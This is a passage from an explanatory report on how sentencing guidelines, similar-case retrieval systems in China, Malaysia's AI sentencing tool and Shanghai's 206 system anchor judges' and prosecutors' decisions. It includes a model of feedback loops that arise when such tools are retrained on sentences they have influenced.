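The long decline after 2006 is consistent with judges having a habit of following the guidelines that weakened over time. Yang also found that judges appointed after the 2005 ruling followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the binding ones, which fits the same explanation. So does a comment from a defender in Lynch's Rural district, who said that advisory sentencing took time to become normal. However, in 2007 the Supreme Court also made departures from the range less likely to be reversed on appeal, which could have caused some of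 the decline.

Habit explains less of what happened later. Judges had all worked under the same binding rules for 17 years, yet by 2025 Northern and Southern Georgia were 40 points apart. Local customs may have preserved the habit in some courts and ended it in others, as Lynch's interviews suggest. Two decades after the ruling, judges still stayed within the range in 69 percent of cases in which the government had not supported a lower sentence. By then, many of the judges had never sentenced anyone under binding guidelines. Agreement with the guidelines, anchoring and the extra work of justifying a variance are all more likely explanations for their decisions than habit.

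### Sentencing without a guideline

The judges in all of these comparisons saw a range, but Merchant found a group of judges who did not always have one. A few federal crimes have no guideline of their own, including some that federal courts borrow from state law when the offense happens on a military base or tribal land. For these crimes, the judge must apply the guideline for the most similar crime, or sentence without one if nothing is similar enough. Judges often disagree about which to do, so some defendants are sentenced with a guideline and others convicted of the same crime are sentenced without one.

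Merchant compiled 434 such cases from 2016 to 2021, using public and confidential court papers. Child abuse was the most common borrowed state crime, with 92 cases. In the 41 that involved physical abuse, judges applied an assault guideline 27 times and no guideline 14 times. The average sentence was 23.3 months with a guideline and 46.9 months without. For repeated drunk driving, sentences were 37 percent longer without a guideline.

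Sentences without a guideline also varied more. In two cases, a child had died and the father admitted negligently putting the child at risk. One father received 180 months, and the other received 24 even though he had a worse criminal record and had admitted a history of physical abuse.

This comparison is useful, but nobody assigned the guidelines at random. A judge who thinks the assault guideline is too lenient for a brutal case has a reason to decide that it doesn't fit. Merchant scored the severity of each case and still found longer sentences without a guideline. But the size of the gap depends on which guideline judges would otherwise have used in the 14 cases without one. Defendants sentenced under the ordinary assault guideline received 8.9 months on average, and those sentenced under the aggravated assault guideline received 36.7. If most of the 14 cases resembled aggravated assault,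 the gap is about 10 months rather than 24.

The pattern did not hold for every crime. People who flew aircraft without a pilot's license received shorter sentences when no guideline applied (5 months on average, compared with 6.8). The two civil disorder defendants sentenced without a guideline received probation, while those sentenced under one averaged 18 months. These samples are too small to support a general rule.

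Judges without a guideline may also look for another number. In a 2022 case outside the main data, a judge sentenced Craig Morrison to 25 years for child abuse, treating his conduct like a different crime that carries a mandatory minimum of that length. According to Merchant, the national average for an offense like Morrison's was between 35 and 60 months, but neither the lawyers nor the judge had access to that figure.

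The guidelines may make sentences harsher for most federal crimes, as many critics assume. Judges who leave the range usually go below it, which suggests that the range makes other sentences longer than they would otherwise be. In the child abuse cases, it seems to have made them shorter. Anchoring would explain both effects, since a number can pull a judgment up or down toward it. Weaker guidelines would therefore shorten sentences only where the range is higher than what judges would choose on their own.

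## Similar-case systems and their effect on judges

A similar-case system could have shown the judge who sentenced Craig Morrison the sentences other courts had given for similar crimes. Such a system does not have to recommend a sentence, so its influence depends on which past judgments it shows and how much weight the judge gives them.

### How the software builds its list

The software first needs the facts of the pending case. A judge or an assistant can enter them, or the software can extract them from the case file. In 2018 China's Supreme People's Court introduced a system that compares judgments and lists the factors judges considered in them, such as "theft" or "confession".

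Next, the software scores past judgments by how closely they resemble the description. A common method, BM25, looks for words that the two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. In simplified form,

score = sum over shared words of (rarity of the word × its frequency in the past judgment)

with adjustments for long judgments and for words that one judgment repeats many times. The usual measure of rarity is

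rarity = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of judgments in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 55,000 judgments, a word that appears in 50,000 of them, perhaps "defendant", has a rarity of about 0.1. A word that appears in only 55, perhaps "osteoporosis", has a rarity of about 6.9.

Newer systems use language models to compare meanings as well as words, but the judge must still decide whether a resemblance matters legally. For example, two robbery judgments may both describe a corner shop, a knife and an escape by scooter, but differ in whether anyone was hurt.

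The judge then receives a ranked list and reads as much of it as time allows. On some platforms, the judge's draft may trigger a deviation alert.

### China's search rules

China's national rules on similar cases took effect on July 31, 2020. They are guidance rather than a judicial interpretation, the Supreme People's Court's formal type of legal rule, as the blog Supreme People’s Court Monitor explained in *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020). According to China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020), judges must search in four situations:

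- The judges hearing the case disagree about the law and plan to refer it to a meeting of senior judges or to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body.
- No clear or settled rule covers the case.
- The court's president or a division head orders a search while supervising the case.
- A search seems necessary for some other reason.

Chinese courts have too many cases to require a search in every one, but the last two situations let a court's leaders require one in almost any case. In November 2021, the Supreme People's Court also began requiring searches in a wider range of its own cases, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*.

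The weight of a past case depends on which court decided or published it. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022) describes this ranking as a pyramid. The last column of the table below gives a classification by two Supreme People's Court judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, which China Justice Observer summarizes.

| Past cases, from the top of the pyramid | Judge's duty if the case is similar | Binding force |
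|---|---|---|
| Guiding Cases | Must follow | Obvious |
| Other cases that the Supreme People's Court published or decided | May consult | Strong but implicit |
| Cases that the province's high court published or decided | May consult | Strong but implicit |
| Judgments of other higher courts and of the judge's own court | May consult | Weak and implicit |

Guiding Cases are decisions that the Supreme People's Court selects from courts around the country, edits and publishes with a short statement of the rule. There were only 229 by May 2024, while the lower classes of cases contain millions of judgments. The implicit force of these judgments comes from the power of higher courts to review lower courts' decisions. A judge can stop searching at the first class that contains a similar case. Below Guiding Cases, the search gives priority to cases from the past three years.

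Prosecutors, defendants and other litigants may submit cases too. If they submit a Guiding Case, the judge must state in the judgment whether the court followed it and why. The judge can respond to other cases less formally. Judges report their search results to colleagues or file them with the case, usually in a closed volume that the litigants and their lawyers cannot see. A lawyer therefore may not get the chance to point out that a listed case differs from the current one in some important way.

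### How often judgments mention past cases

Between 2019 and 2021, published judgments rarely showed judges following past cases. One legal scholar searched China Judgments Online, the courts' public database, and collected more than 10,000 judgments that mentioned guiding cases or a similar-case search. Many litigants had used the term "guiding case" loosely. After the scholar excluded these mistaken uses and merged linked judgments, 806 disputes involving a genuine Guiding Case remained.

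| What the court did | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited a Guiding Case on its own initiative | 173 | 21.5% |
| Followed a Guiding Case that a litigant cited | 24 | 3.0% |
| Responded to a litigant's Guiding Case but did not follow it | 74 | 9.2% |
| Ignored a litigant's Guiding Case | 524 | 65.0% |
| Other | 11 | 1.4% |

Another 2,883 disputes involved a similar-case search. Courts said they had applied similar cases in 171 of these, or 6 percent. In 85 percent, they did not respond to a litigant who had submitted a case or asked for a search. These figures cover only disputes in which someone raised the subject. Chinese courts resolved 28.7 million cases in 2020, and only about one in 13,000 referred to a Guiding Case.

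Many English-language accounts nevertheless call Guiding Cases "de facto binding", on the theory that judges follow them to avoid reversal on appeal. The scholar rejects this view. Chinese statutes list the grounds for overturning a judgment, and failure to follow a Guiding Case is not one of them, although it may help to show that a court misapplied the law. The scholar also found no appeals court that had overturned a decision expressly because the lower court ignored or misapplied a Guiding Case.

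The two examples offered by supporters of the theory are weak evidence for it. In one, the appeals court raised an award from 3,000 to 5,000 yuan without mentioning the Guiding Case the claimant had cited. In the other, the appeals court called the lower court's use of a Guiding Case inappropriate but upheld the decision.

Judges can also easily distinguish a Guiding Case from the case before them. Guiding Case 24, the most frequently cited, concerned a pedestrian whose osteoporosis worsened her injuries when a car hit her. The Supreme People's Court endorsed full compensation because she was not at fault. Later courts often treated osteoporosis as a normal part of aging but heart disease or dementia as an illness, and some reduced compensation by as much as 80–90 percent. Most courts refused to apply the case to injuries outside traffic accidents.

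A later ruling weakens the claim about appeals. *Detecting the influence of the Chinese guiding cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a December 2021 decision in which the high court of Liaoning province sent a case back because two lower courts had not addressed a similar Guiding Case, an omission the high court thought had led to a wrong result. A single ruling does not establish a general practice, but it shows that ignoring a Guiding Case can carry a risk.

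The scholar's evidence is strong on whether appeals courts openly enforce Guiding Cases, but weaker on whether judges follow past cases against their own views, because we can't tell from a judgment what effect a case had if the judgment never mentions it. The public database is also incomplete. Ordinary similar cases may have more influence than Guiding Cases, since some come from the court that would hear the appeal. One trial judge wrote that a decision of the court directly above had "weak, latent binding force" on him.

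Some judges use the searches to find facts as well as law. One looked up the usual daily compensation for the loss of a truck. Others checked how many compensation claims a shopper had brought before, to decide whether the shopper was a genuine consumer or bought faulty goods for profit. Such searches influence what the judge believes happened, and a comparison of sentences would not detect that influence.

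### Influence without citation

In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) tested whether judges use cases they do not cite. In 2016 they gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province up to 50 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real one from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding the army's crimes even if he had not aimed his support specifically at those crimes.

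Each judge received the lawyers' arguments, the statute, the trial judgment and one of three earlier decisions, chosen at random. Two of the earlier decisions were only loosely relevant, and 32 of the 38 judges who received one of them upheld the conviction. In the third, the tribunal had acquitted a man who had done essentially the same thing as the defendant, and only four of the ten judges who received it upheld the conviction.

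The researchers' computer also recorded what the judges read. About two-thirds opened the earlier decision before the statute, and on average they spent 2.9 minutes on the decision and 0.8 minutes on the statute. But only 14 of the 48 mentioned the earlier decision in their written reasons, and six of those declined to follow it. American judges in a parallel experiment, by contrast, generally cited the earlier decision and often claimed to follow it, but it had no detectable effect on their rulings.

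Citation counts can therefore miss real influence in one country and suggest influence that does not exist in another. The size of the effect in China is uncertain because the estimate comes from ten judges. Five of the six judges who had a sympathetic defendant overturned the conviction, compared with one of the other four. The judges also knew almost nothing about international criminal law and may have needed the earlier decision more than they would in an ordinary Chinese case.

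Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, used a more familiar problem and found a smaller effect. They asked 407 judges about a woman who had killed her abusive boyfriend after living with him for three months. Chinese rules allow leniency for a "long-term" victim of abuse. About half the judges also read that a court in Henan province, which had no authority over them, had been lenient to a woman in a similar case after two months. Among the judges who answered, 83 percent of those who read about the Henan case thought the woman qualified for leniency, compared with 74 percent of the others.

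The Henan case had no detectable effect on the length of the judges' sentences, though. The summary described the Henan sentence as lenient without giving its length in months, so the judges had no number to anchor on, whereas a similar-case system usually shows them one.

### Borrowed wording

Chen, Li and colleagues looked for uncited influence in real judgments by searching for wording that judges had borrowed from Guiding Cases. They compared the official rule summaries of Guiding Cases 24 and 60 with the reasoning in Beijing and Shanghai court decisions, drawn from a collection of about 3 million documents. Guiding Case 60 concerns food labels that emphasize a valuable ingredient.

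Their program adapts a method for comparing genetic sequences. It finds four characters in a row that both texts contain, then extends the match one character at a time for as long as the passages remain similar enough. It measures similarity as

similarity = 1 − *d* / *l*

where *l* is the length of the passages and *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one passage into the other. Two 17-character passages that are four changes apart score 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. People with legal training then checked every match and discarded those that shared only stock legal phrases.

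| Judgments in Beijing and Shanghai | Guiding Case 24 | Guiding Case 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the Guiding Case in their reasoning | 46 | 22 |
| Borrowed from it without citing it there | 280 | 76 |

Courts borrowed from Guiding Case 24 without citing it six times as often as they cited it. About 400 judgments appeared to raise the same question as the case, and in roughly 70 percent of them the court borrowed from it without citing it in the reasoning. For Guiding Case 60, the figure was about 12 percent. In one judgment about a dislocated hip, the court repeated a passage from Guiding Case 24 almost word for word, changing the victim's name and a few facts. Other courts mixed phrases from Guiding Case 60 with the text of food regulations and cited only the regulations.

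Chen and colleagues offer several reasons why a judge might follow a Guiding Case without citing it. Chinese legal doctrine does not treat past judgments as law, and some judges believe that citing a Guiding Case gives the losing side another ground for appeal. A judge who follows the case without naming it still has the protection of an approved answer and avoids giving the losing side that ground.

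Borrowed wording is good evidence that judges used the Guiding Cases. The researchers searched judgments that predated Guiding Case 24 for its detailed arguments and found none. But a judge who already thought the victim deserved full compensation might have copied a convenient explanation, in which case the Guiding Case changed the wording of the judgment but not the result. The researchers studied two of the most frequently cited Guiding Cases, so most others probably have less influence.

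### An experiment with skewed lists

The most direct test of similar-case software varied the list of past judgments while keeping the pending case the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, recruited 94 people who were studying, or about to study, criminal law at master's level or above, 82 of whom had passed China's national judicial exam. The researchers excluded five who finished in under half an hour, because the tasks took about 75 minutes on average.

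Participants chose prison sentences in four real cases: an injury, a robbery, a rape and a murder. They already knew the crime and the relevant law. For each case, the researchers took the 30 most similar judgments from a research collection and sorted them by sentence into the ten lightest, the middle ten and the ten harshest. They then drew six judgments at random to make one of three lists:

- The light list had three light and three middle sentences.
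- The balanced list had two from each group.
- The harsh list had three middle and three harsh sentences.

Each participant received a randomly chosen type of list for each case. The average sentences, in months, were:

| Case | Real court's sentence | Light list | Balanced list | Harsh list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
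| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

Compared with the balanced list, the harsh list added about 12 months to the sentence for the robbery, 5 for the rape and 26 for the murder, increases of between 14 and 34 percent. These three differences were statistically significant. The harsh list's effect in the injury case was not, and neither was the light list's effect in any of the four cases.

In the injury case, ten participants chose a penalty milder than imprisonment. Unexpectedly, six of them had seen the harsh list, four the balanced list and none the light list. In interviews, all ten said the past cases had influenced them. Some had reasoned that the pending case was much less serious than cases that had led to less than a year in prison, and so deserved a milder kind of penalty. A harsh example can therefore lead to a more lenient sentence when the past case looks more serious than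 the pending one.

The main result is convincing for robbery, where participants with the harsh list gave sentences about 50 percent longer than participants with the light list did. The other results are less secure because the researchers made 12 comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by accident. After a strict adjustment, only the robbery result would remain significant. The participants were mostly students with little experience of sentencing. Every group saw a list, so the experiment does not show how people would have sentenced without one.

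It also does not show that the participants reasoned badly, since they could not have known that the researchers had skewed the lists. In three of the four cases, the harsh list even brought the average sentence closer to the real court's than the balanced list did. The danger lies in how the judgments are selected, because a ranking method that happened to favor longer sentences could make careful judges harsher without their noticing anything wrong.

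### When an alert goes to a superior

A judge who privately receives a list of similar cases can ignore it. A deviation alert makes her less free to do so if she must explain herself to someone with power over her career, as in the Chinese courts that Luo describes.

Chinese judges have reason to take such a conversation seriously. Chen and colleagues, citing Ng and Chan's research on China's experiment in "quantified judging", explain that judges' performance ratings depend partly on how many of their decisions are appealed and reversed. They add that ratings affect promotion and pay. A Supreme People's Court judge has also warned that judges could be disciplined if they obviously depart from a Guiding Case and reach an unfair judgment as a result. The court presented the 2020 search rules partly as a way to advance judicial accountability reform, according to China Daily's *SPC issues guidance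 on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020).

Suppose past sentences for similar robberies average 40 months, and the system flags any draft more than 25 percent away from that. A judge who thinks 26 months is right can explain herself to her superiors or impose 30 months and avoid the alert. If she chooses 30, the advice has bound her in practice, although the law still allowed 26. Her 30-month sentence then enters the database. As more judges do the same, the recorded sentences become more alike, and an independent judge's sentence looks more unusual. A system that sets its limit by the spread of past sentences would then flag even smaller differences.

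Alerts can also catch typing errors, overlooked prior convictions and sentences that a judge shortened for a bribe. A superior who asks for reasons and accepts good ones may improve decisions without forcing judges to agree with the system. The effect depends on how often superiors accept explanations and what happens to judges who give many.

The available research describes these pressures but does not measure how much alerts change sentences. Researchers could compare courts that introduced alerts at different times, or look for an unusual number of sentences just inside the limit. Alabama gives some reason to expect an effect, since its guidelines changed sentences much more once judges needed a listed reason to depart from them. But a Chinese judge who receives an alert has to satisfy a superior, not a legal rule as in Alabama.

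### Voluntary systems in other countries

Courts elsewhere have tried similar systems without the supervision. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Strathclyde developed a sentencing information system for Scotland's High Court. A judge selected features of the offense and the offender, and the system displayed the range of sentences the court had imposed in matching cases. It did not recommend a sentence or notify anyone if the judge chose an unusual one. Judges did not have to consult it, and it eventually fell out of use.

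The system in New South Wales, Australia, has lasted longer. The state's Judicial Commission provides graphs of past penalties for each offense, which users can narrow by details such as a guilty plea or a previous record. Prosecutors and defense lawyers can also use the service, so they can argue in court about whether the statistics fit the case. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), the High Court of Australia warned that a record of past sentences shows the range courts have imposed but not that the range is correct.

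There is little evidence on whether either system changed the sentences judges gave. Records of use would not settle the question, because a judge may consult the statistics only to confirm a decision she has already made. But Scotland's experience suggests that judges may stop consulting advice when nobody requires them to look at it.

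## Sentence recommendations computed from past judgments

The Scottish and Australian systems show judges how courts have sentenced similar offenders and let the judges decide the sentence, while Malaysia's system proposes a specific sentence. Prosecutors in Shanghai use software that also predicts a sentence, which can influence the recommendation they send to the judge.

### How the Malaysian tool works

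Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak first used their tool, AI in Court Sentencing, in February 2020. The developer trained it on sentences from 2014 to 2019 in the courts' database. Mohd Nizam (2021) reports in *Seeing Eye to AI*, from an interview with the courts' AI committee, that the project took about six months and that the model is confidential.

Outsiders therefore have to guess at the method. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, discuss two standard candidates. One is linear regression, which for a drug offense might calculate

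months = *a* + *b* × (grams of the drug) + *c* × (prior convictions) + other factors

where the computer picks *a*, *b* and *c* so that the results come as close as possible to past sentences. The other is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one outcome rather than another, such as prison rather than a fine.

The choice of method affects how a magistrate should read the result. Daud (2022) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* that in the February 2020 methamphetamine case against Denis Modili, the tool gave its ten-month recommendation a probability of 54.31 percent. Daud explains that the tool attaches a percentage to its recommendation of a fine or imprisonment. If 54.31 percent was the probability of prison, a fine was almost as likely, and the magistrate had reason to hesitate before jailing Modili at all. If it was the probability of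 a ten-month term, that term was fairly typical of past cases. A magistrate who doesn't know which probability the figure is can't tell how much weight to give it.

In July 2021, lower courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam, on the Malaysian peninsula, began using a version for 20 common offenses, including assault, theft and traffic violations. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) notes that this version also relies on past sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo.

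### How often judges followed it

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, analyzed rape and drug possession cases from the pilot in Sabah and Sarawak. Judges followed the recommendation in a third of these cases (Chandran 2022, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*). Some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak to deter.

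Chandran does not give the number of cases, so we can't tell how precise the reported rate is. If judges followed three recommendations out of nine, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. If they followed 300 out of 900, the range would be about 30 to 36 percent.

Even if the figure of one third were accurate, it would not be comparable with the American adherence rates. A federal judge can match a guideline range of 78–97 months with any of 20 whole-month sentences, while a Malaysian magistrate can match a recommendation of 10 months with only one. The figure also would not show that the recommendations had no influence on the other two thirds of sentences. If a magistrate would have given 18 months on her own but imposes 12 after seeing a recommendation of 10, she has departed from the recommendation even though it shortened the sentence by six months.

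The courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that magistrates used the tool in more than 90 percent of cases. This figure includes cases where they consulted the tool but disagreed with it. Together, the two figures suggest that magistrates nearly always looked at the recommendation and often imposed a different sentence, but the figures come from different sources and may cover different periods.

### Three reported cases

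On appeal, a second reviewer sees the magistrate's sentence and sometimes the recommendation behind it. Daud and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice between them describe three cases.

| Case | Recommendation | Sentence | Result of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Modili (2020), 0.01 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced to 6 months |
| Adrian Kheung (2021), causing hurt | Fine of 800–1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
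| Sukerdi bin Damit (2025), 0.07 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected before the sentencing. He accepted that the magistrate was free to decide whether to use the tool, but said "I fear it might affect the court's thinking", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The magistrate replied that the tool would help her decide. She had the recommendation read to Modili before accepting his guilty plea a second time, then sentenced him to two months more than it recommended, partly because drug cases were so common in the area.

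The High Court halved that sentence from 12 months to 6, four months less than the tool had recommended. The magistrate's override had therefore moved the sentence further from the one the High Court chose. The court did not address Ismail's argument that using the tool was unconstitutional. It also gave no reasons, so other magistrates and the tool's developers could not learn from the decision what was wrong with the magistrate's 12 months or the tool's 10.

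Ismail told Chandran that the tool "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its figure without question. Accounts conflict on whether the case of his own client, Modili, is an example. Chandran writes that the judge followed the recommendation in the sentence Ismail appealed, but Daud and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice both record that Modili received more than the tool had recommended.

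Sukerdi's appeal is a better example of what worried Ismail. He argued that the ten-month sentence the tool had recommended was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had considered the relevant factors and applied the right principles. That is a normal way to review a sentence, but it doesn't show whether the magistrate reached ten months independently of the tool.

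Three cases are too few to show how often magistrates accept the tool's figure. In June 2025, the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* announced a project to interview Malaysian judges and magistrates, and described a "significant gap" in knowledge about their views of the tool.

### China's recommendations from prosecutors

A district court in China's Shandong province introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025). In most Chinese criminal cases today, however, the prosecutor recommends a sentence to the judge.

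This happens through the plea leniency system, in which a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment in return for a lighter sentence. Lin and Li describe the two main rules in *Bindingness or Determinacy*. Since 2018, the Criminal Procedure Law has required courts to "generally adopt" the prosecutor's recommendation in these cases. Under guidance from 2019, prosecutors should generally recommend an exact sentence rather than a range. The recommendation remains advisory because a judge may refuse it, but the law treats acceptance as normal, much as Alabama's presumptive guidelines did.

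Shanghai's prosecutors can base their recommendations on the "206" system, which retrieves similar cases and predicts a sentence from more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the offense. According to Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, prosecutors may show the prediction to a defendant while negotiating. A prosecutor might point to a predicted sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in exchange for a guilty plea.

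A defendant who takes that offer has accepted the figure before the judge sees it, so no one in court has much reason to dispute it. Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that a prosecutor has used it.

### Deference, better prediction or easier cases

Wu and Lin report that judges accepted 75.8 percent of the recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 percent of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23 percent less time. Judges may have accepted more of the AI-supported recommendations because they deferred to the software, but the difference has at least two other possible explanations.

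Prosecutors may have used the software more often in easier cases. Suppose judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in routine cases and 50 percent in complicated ones, whether or not the prosecutor had AI support. If 86 percent of the AI-supported cases and 52 percent of the others were routine, the acceptance rates would be 75.8 and 65.6 percent, the same as in Shanghai. Routine cases also finish sooner, so this difference could also explain the time saved. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* does not report how the AI-supported cases were chosen, how many there were or whether the comparison adjusted for difficulty.

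The software may also have helped prosecutors predict what judges would do anyway. It learned from past verdicts, so its figure should be close to the usual sentence. A judge who would give 24 months might accept any recommendation within three months of that. She would reject a prosecutor's unaided recommendation of 30 months but accept one of 25 based on the software. The acceptance rate would rise because the prosecutor had adapted to the judge, and her sentence would change by only a month.

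If deference were the cause, the same judge would now impose 30 months because the prosecutor recommended it with the software's support. This would explain the gap only if she knew about the software or used it herself. She may well do so, because the developers designed 206 for judges as well as prosecutors. But if she and the prosecutor both look at the same prediction, they don't reach their agreement independently.

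The acceptance rate rises under all three explanations, but the recommendations and sentences would change in different ways.

| Explanation | Recommendations in comparable cases | Sentences in comparable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Better prediction | Closer to what judges usually impose | Nearly unchanged |
| Deference | May move in any direction | Move toward the recommendation |

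Researchers could tell these apart by giving prosecutors the software in a random selection of cases and comparing the sentences as well as the acceptance rates. Until someone does, the ten-point gap is weak evidence that the software made judges more deferential.

The evidence that prosecutors defer is stronger. In *Access to technology, access to justice*, Wu and Lin (2025) report from their fieldwork that prosecutors who saw the software's figure first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. They describe this difficulty but do not measure its effect in months. They also warn that officials can blame the software, or its developer, for a wrong sentence. They present both effects as risks that well-designed court procedures could reduce.

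If prosecutors do anchor on the software, it can influence a judge who has never seen it:

influence on the sentence = influence on the prosecutor × the prosecutor's influence on the judge

If prosecutors change their recommendation by 0.8 months for each one-month change in the software's figure, and judges change the sentence by 0.7 months for each one-month change in the recommendation, then a one-month change in the software's figure changes the sentence by 0.56 months. A study of the judge alone would attribute this whole effect to the prosecutor.

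### Whether legal force or precision drives acceptance

Many Chinese legal scholars believe that prosecutors now dominate sentencing. Lin and Li used 32,916 judgments in drunk-driving cases to test whether the 2018 rule on adopting prosecutors' sentencing recommendations explains this. Judges accepted the recommendations at an extremely high rate both before and after the rule, so Lin and Li conclude that its legal force had little to do with the high rate.

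Lin and Li then compared three kinds of recommendation: general ones, which name no specific term; ranges, such as two to four months; and exact terms, such as three months. Using statistical matching to compare otherwise similar cases, they found that judges' decisions differed significantly between general recommendations and ranges, and between ranges and exact terms. They suggest that prosecutors and judges had gradually reached a shared understanding of what drunk driving deserves, and that an exact term then acted as an anchor, leaving judges less room to choose.

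The study is much larger than the anchoring experiments and uses real sentences, but its first result applies mainly to offenses like drunk driving. A new rule can barely raise the acceptance rate where judges already accept nearly every recommendation. The rule may have mattered more for crimes on which prosecutors and judges disagreed. That would fit the evidence from Alabama, where a stronger legal duty had its largest effect on the harshest judges.

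The result on precision is harder to attribute to other causes, but matching can only account for facts in the records. Prosecutors may have named an exact sentence when they were confident of what the judge would do and left the sentence open when they were not. Precision would then partly reflect agreement that already existed. Researchers could test this by checking whether sentences changed in cases of every kind after prosecutors' offices switched to exact recommendations on a fixed date.

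If precision itself has an effect, the format of computed advice matters. The Malaysian tool gave a single figure for Modili and a range for Kheung. Judges might follow a single figure more closely than a range, even when the underlying prediction is no more certain.

### When recommendations become training data

A computed recommendation can also affect the data behind later recommendations. The Malaysian tool began with sentences from 2014 to 2019, which judges had chosen without it. If its developer adds newer sentences, some will come from judges who had seen its advice.

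The legal scholar Vincent Chiao, whose proposal Mohd Nizam describes, sees an advantage in this kind of updating because the algorithm can learn from judges' significant departures from its predictions and keep up with changes in judicial opinion. This works well if judges depart from a prediction as far as they disagree with it. If the recommendation leads them to depart less, the new data understate their disagreement.

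A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose judges sentence a batch of similar cases, and the developer then retrains the tool on that batch alone. The next recommendation is the average sentence in the batch:

next recommendation = *w* × current recommendation + (1 − *w*) × judges' own view

Here *w* is the causal influence of the advice, between 0 and 1. Suppose the tool recommends 24 months for an offense, but attitudes have changed and judges deciding alone would now give 12. With *w* at 0.5, they impose 18 months, which becomes the next recommendation. The recommendation after that is 15 months.

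| Rounds of retraining | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 22.8 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 19.1 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 16.2 | 24.0 |

After *n* rounds, the recommendation is 12 + 12 × *w*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *w* is below 1, the recommendation approaches 12, but at 0.9 it takes between six and seven rounds to get halfway. If the developer retrained the tool once a year, defendants would spend most of a decade receiving sentences much longer than judges would have chosen on their own. At 1, the recommendation never changes, because the sentences don't reflect the judges' own views at all.

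The differences between judges also shrink. Suppose three judges would give 6, 12 and 18 months without a recommendation. After seeing a recommendation of 24 months, they impose the following sentences.

| Judge's own view | Sentence at *w* = 0.5 | Sentence at *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 22.2 |
| 12 | 18 | 22.8 |
| 18 | 21 | 23.4 |

The gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge falls from 12 months to 6 in the middle column and to 1.2 in the last. In general, the spread of sentences is (1 − *w*) times the spread of the judges' own views. A developer looking at the last column would conclude that courts agree almost perfectly on about 23 months, although none of the three judges would have given more than 18 without the tool. The tool could then give its next recommendation with high confidence, and a magistrate who still preferred 12 months would appear to be an extreme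 outlier.

The model also treats judges' own views as fixed, but new judges may learn what is normal from the sentences around them. If *w* is 0.9 and judges' views also move a tenth of the way toward the recommendation in each round, the views and the recommendation both settle at 18 months. Half of the original discrepancy then becomes permanent, and judges no longer disagree with the advice.

### Testing the model

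This arithmetic does not show that any court is in such a loop. Developers may keep older sentences in the data, which would slow any change. They may also never retrain the tool, in which case the recommendation would stay at 24 months however independent the judges were. Chandran could not reach Sarawak Information Systems to ask whether it had expanded its database.

Appeals can also interrupt the loop, but only if their results enter the data. If the developer recorded the magistrate's 12-month sentence for Modili instead of the High Court's 6 months, the tool would learn from a sentence that a higher court had rejected.

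The most important unknown is *w*. Judges' responses to Maryland's worksheet errors correspond to a *w* of roughly 0.2 for drug crimes and 0.4 or 0.7 for violent crimes, depending on the direction of the error. At 0.2, a recommendation of 24 months would fall to 12.5 after two rounds, and the loop would have little effect. For *w* to be near 0.9, judges would have to be far more deferential than Maryland's were, which could happen where they have little experience with an offense or must answer to superiors for departing from a recommendation.

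Courts could measure *w* by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases to see what judges decide without it. The sentences in those cases would also give the developer training data that the tool had not influenced. To test the loop, researchers would need successive versions of the tool, the dates of the judgments used to build each one, and sentences from similar courts without the tool. If the model is right, sentences in courts with the tool should grow more alike and respond more slowly to changes in attitudes or laws.

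Researchers could also study Malaysia's expansion of the tool to peninsular courts. The recommendations there were based on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, so they did not simply repeat the peninsular courts' own past practice. Researchers could choose offenses for which the two regions' sentences differed before July 2021 and check whether peninsular sentences then moved toward those in Sabah and Sarawak. Courts that received the tool in later phases could serve as a comparison.

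## Risk scores and how often judges override them

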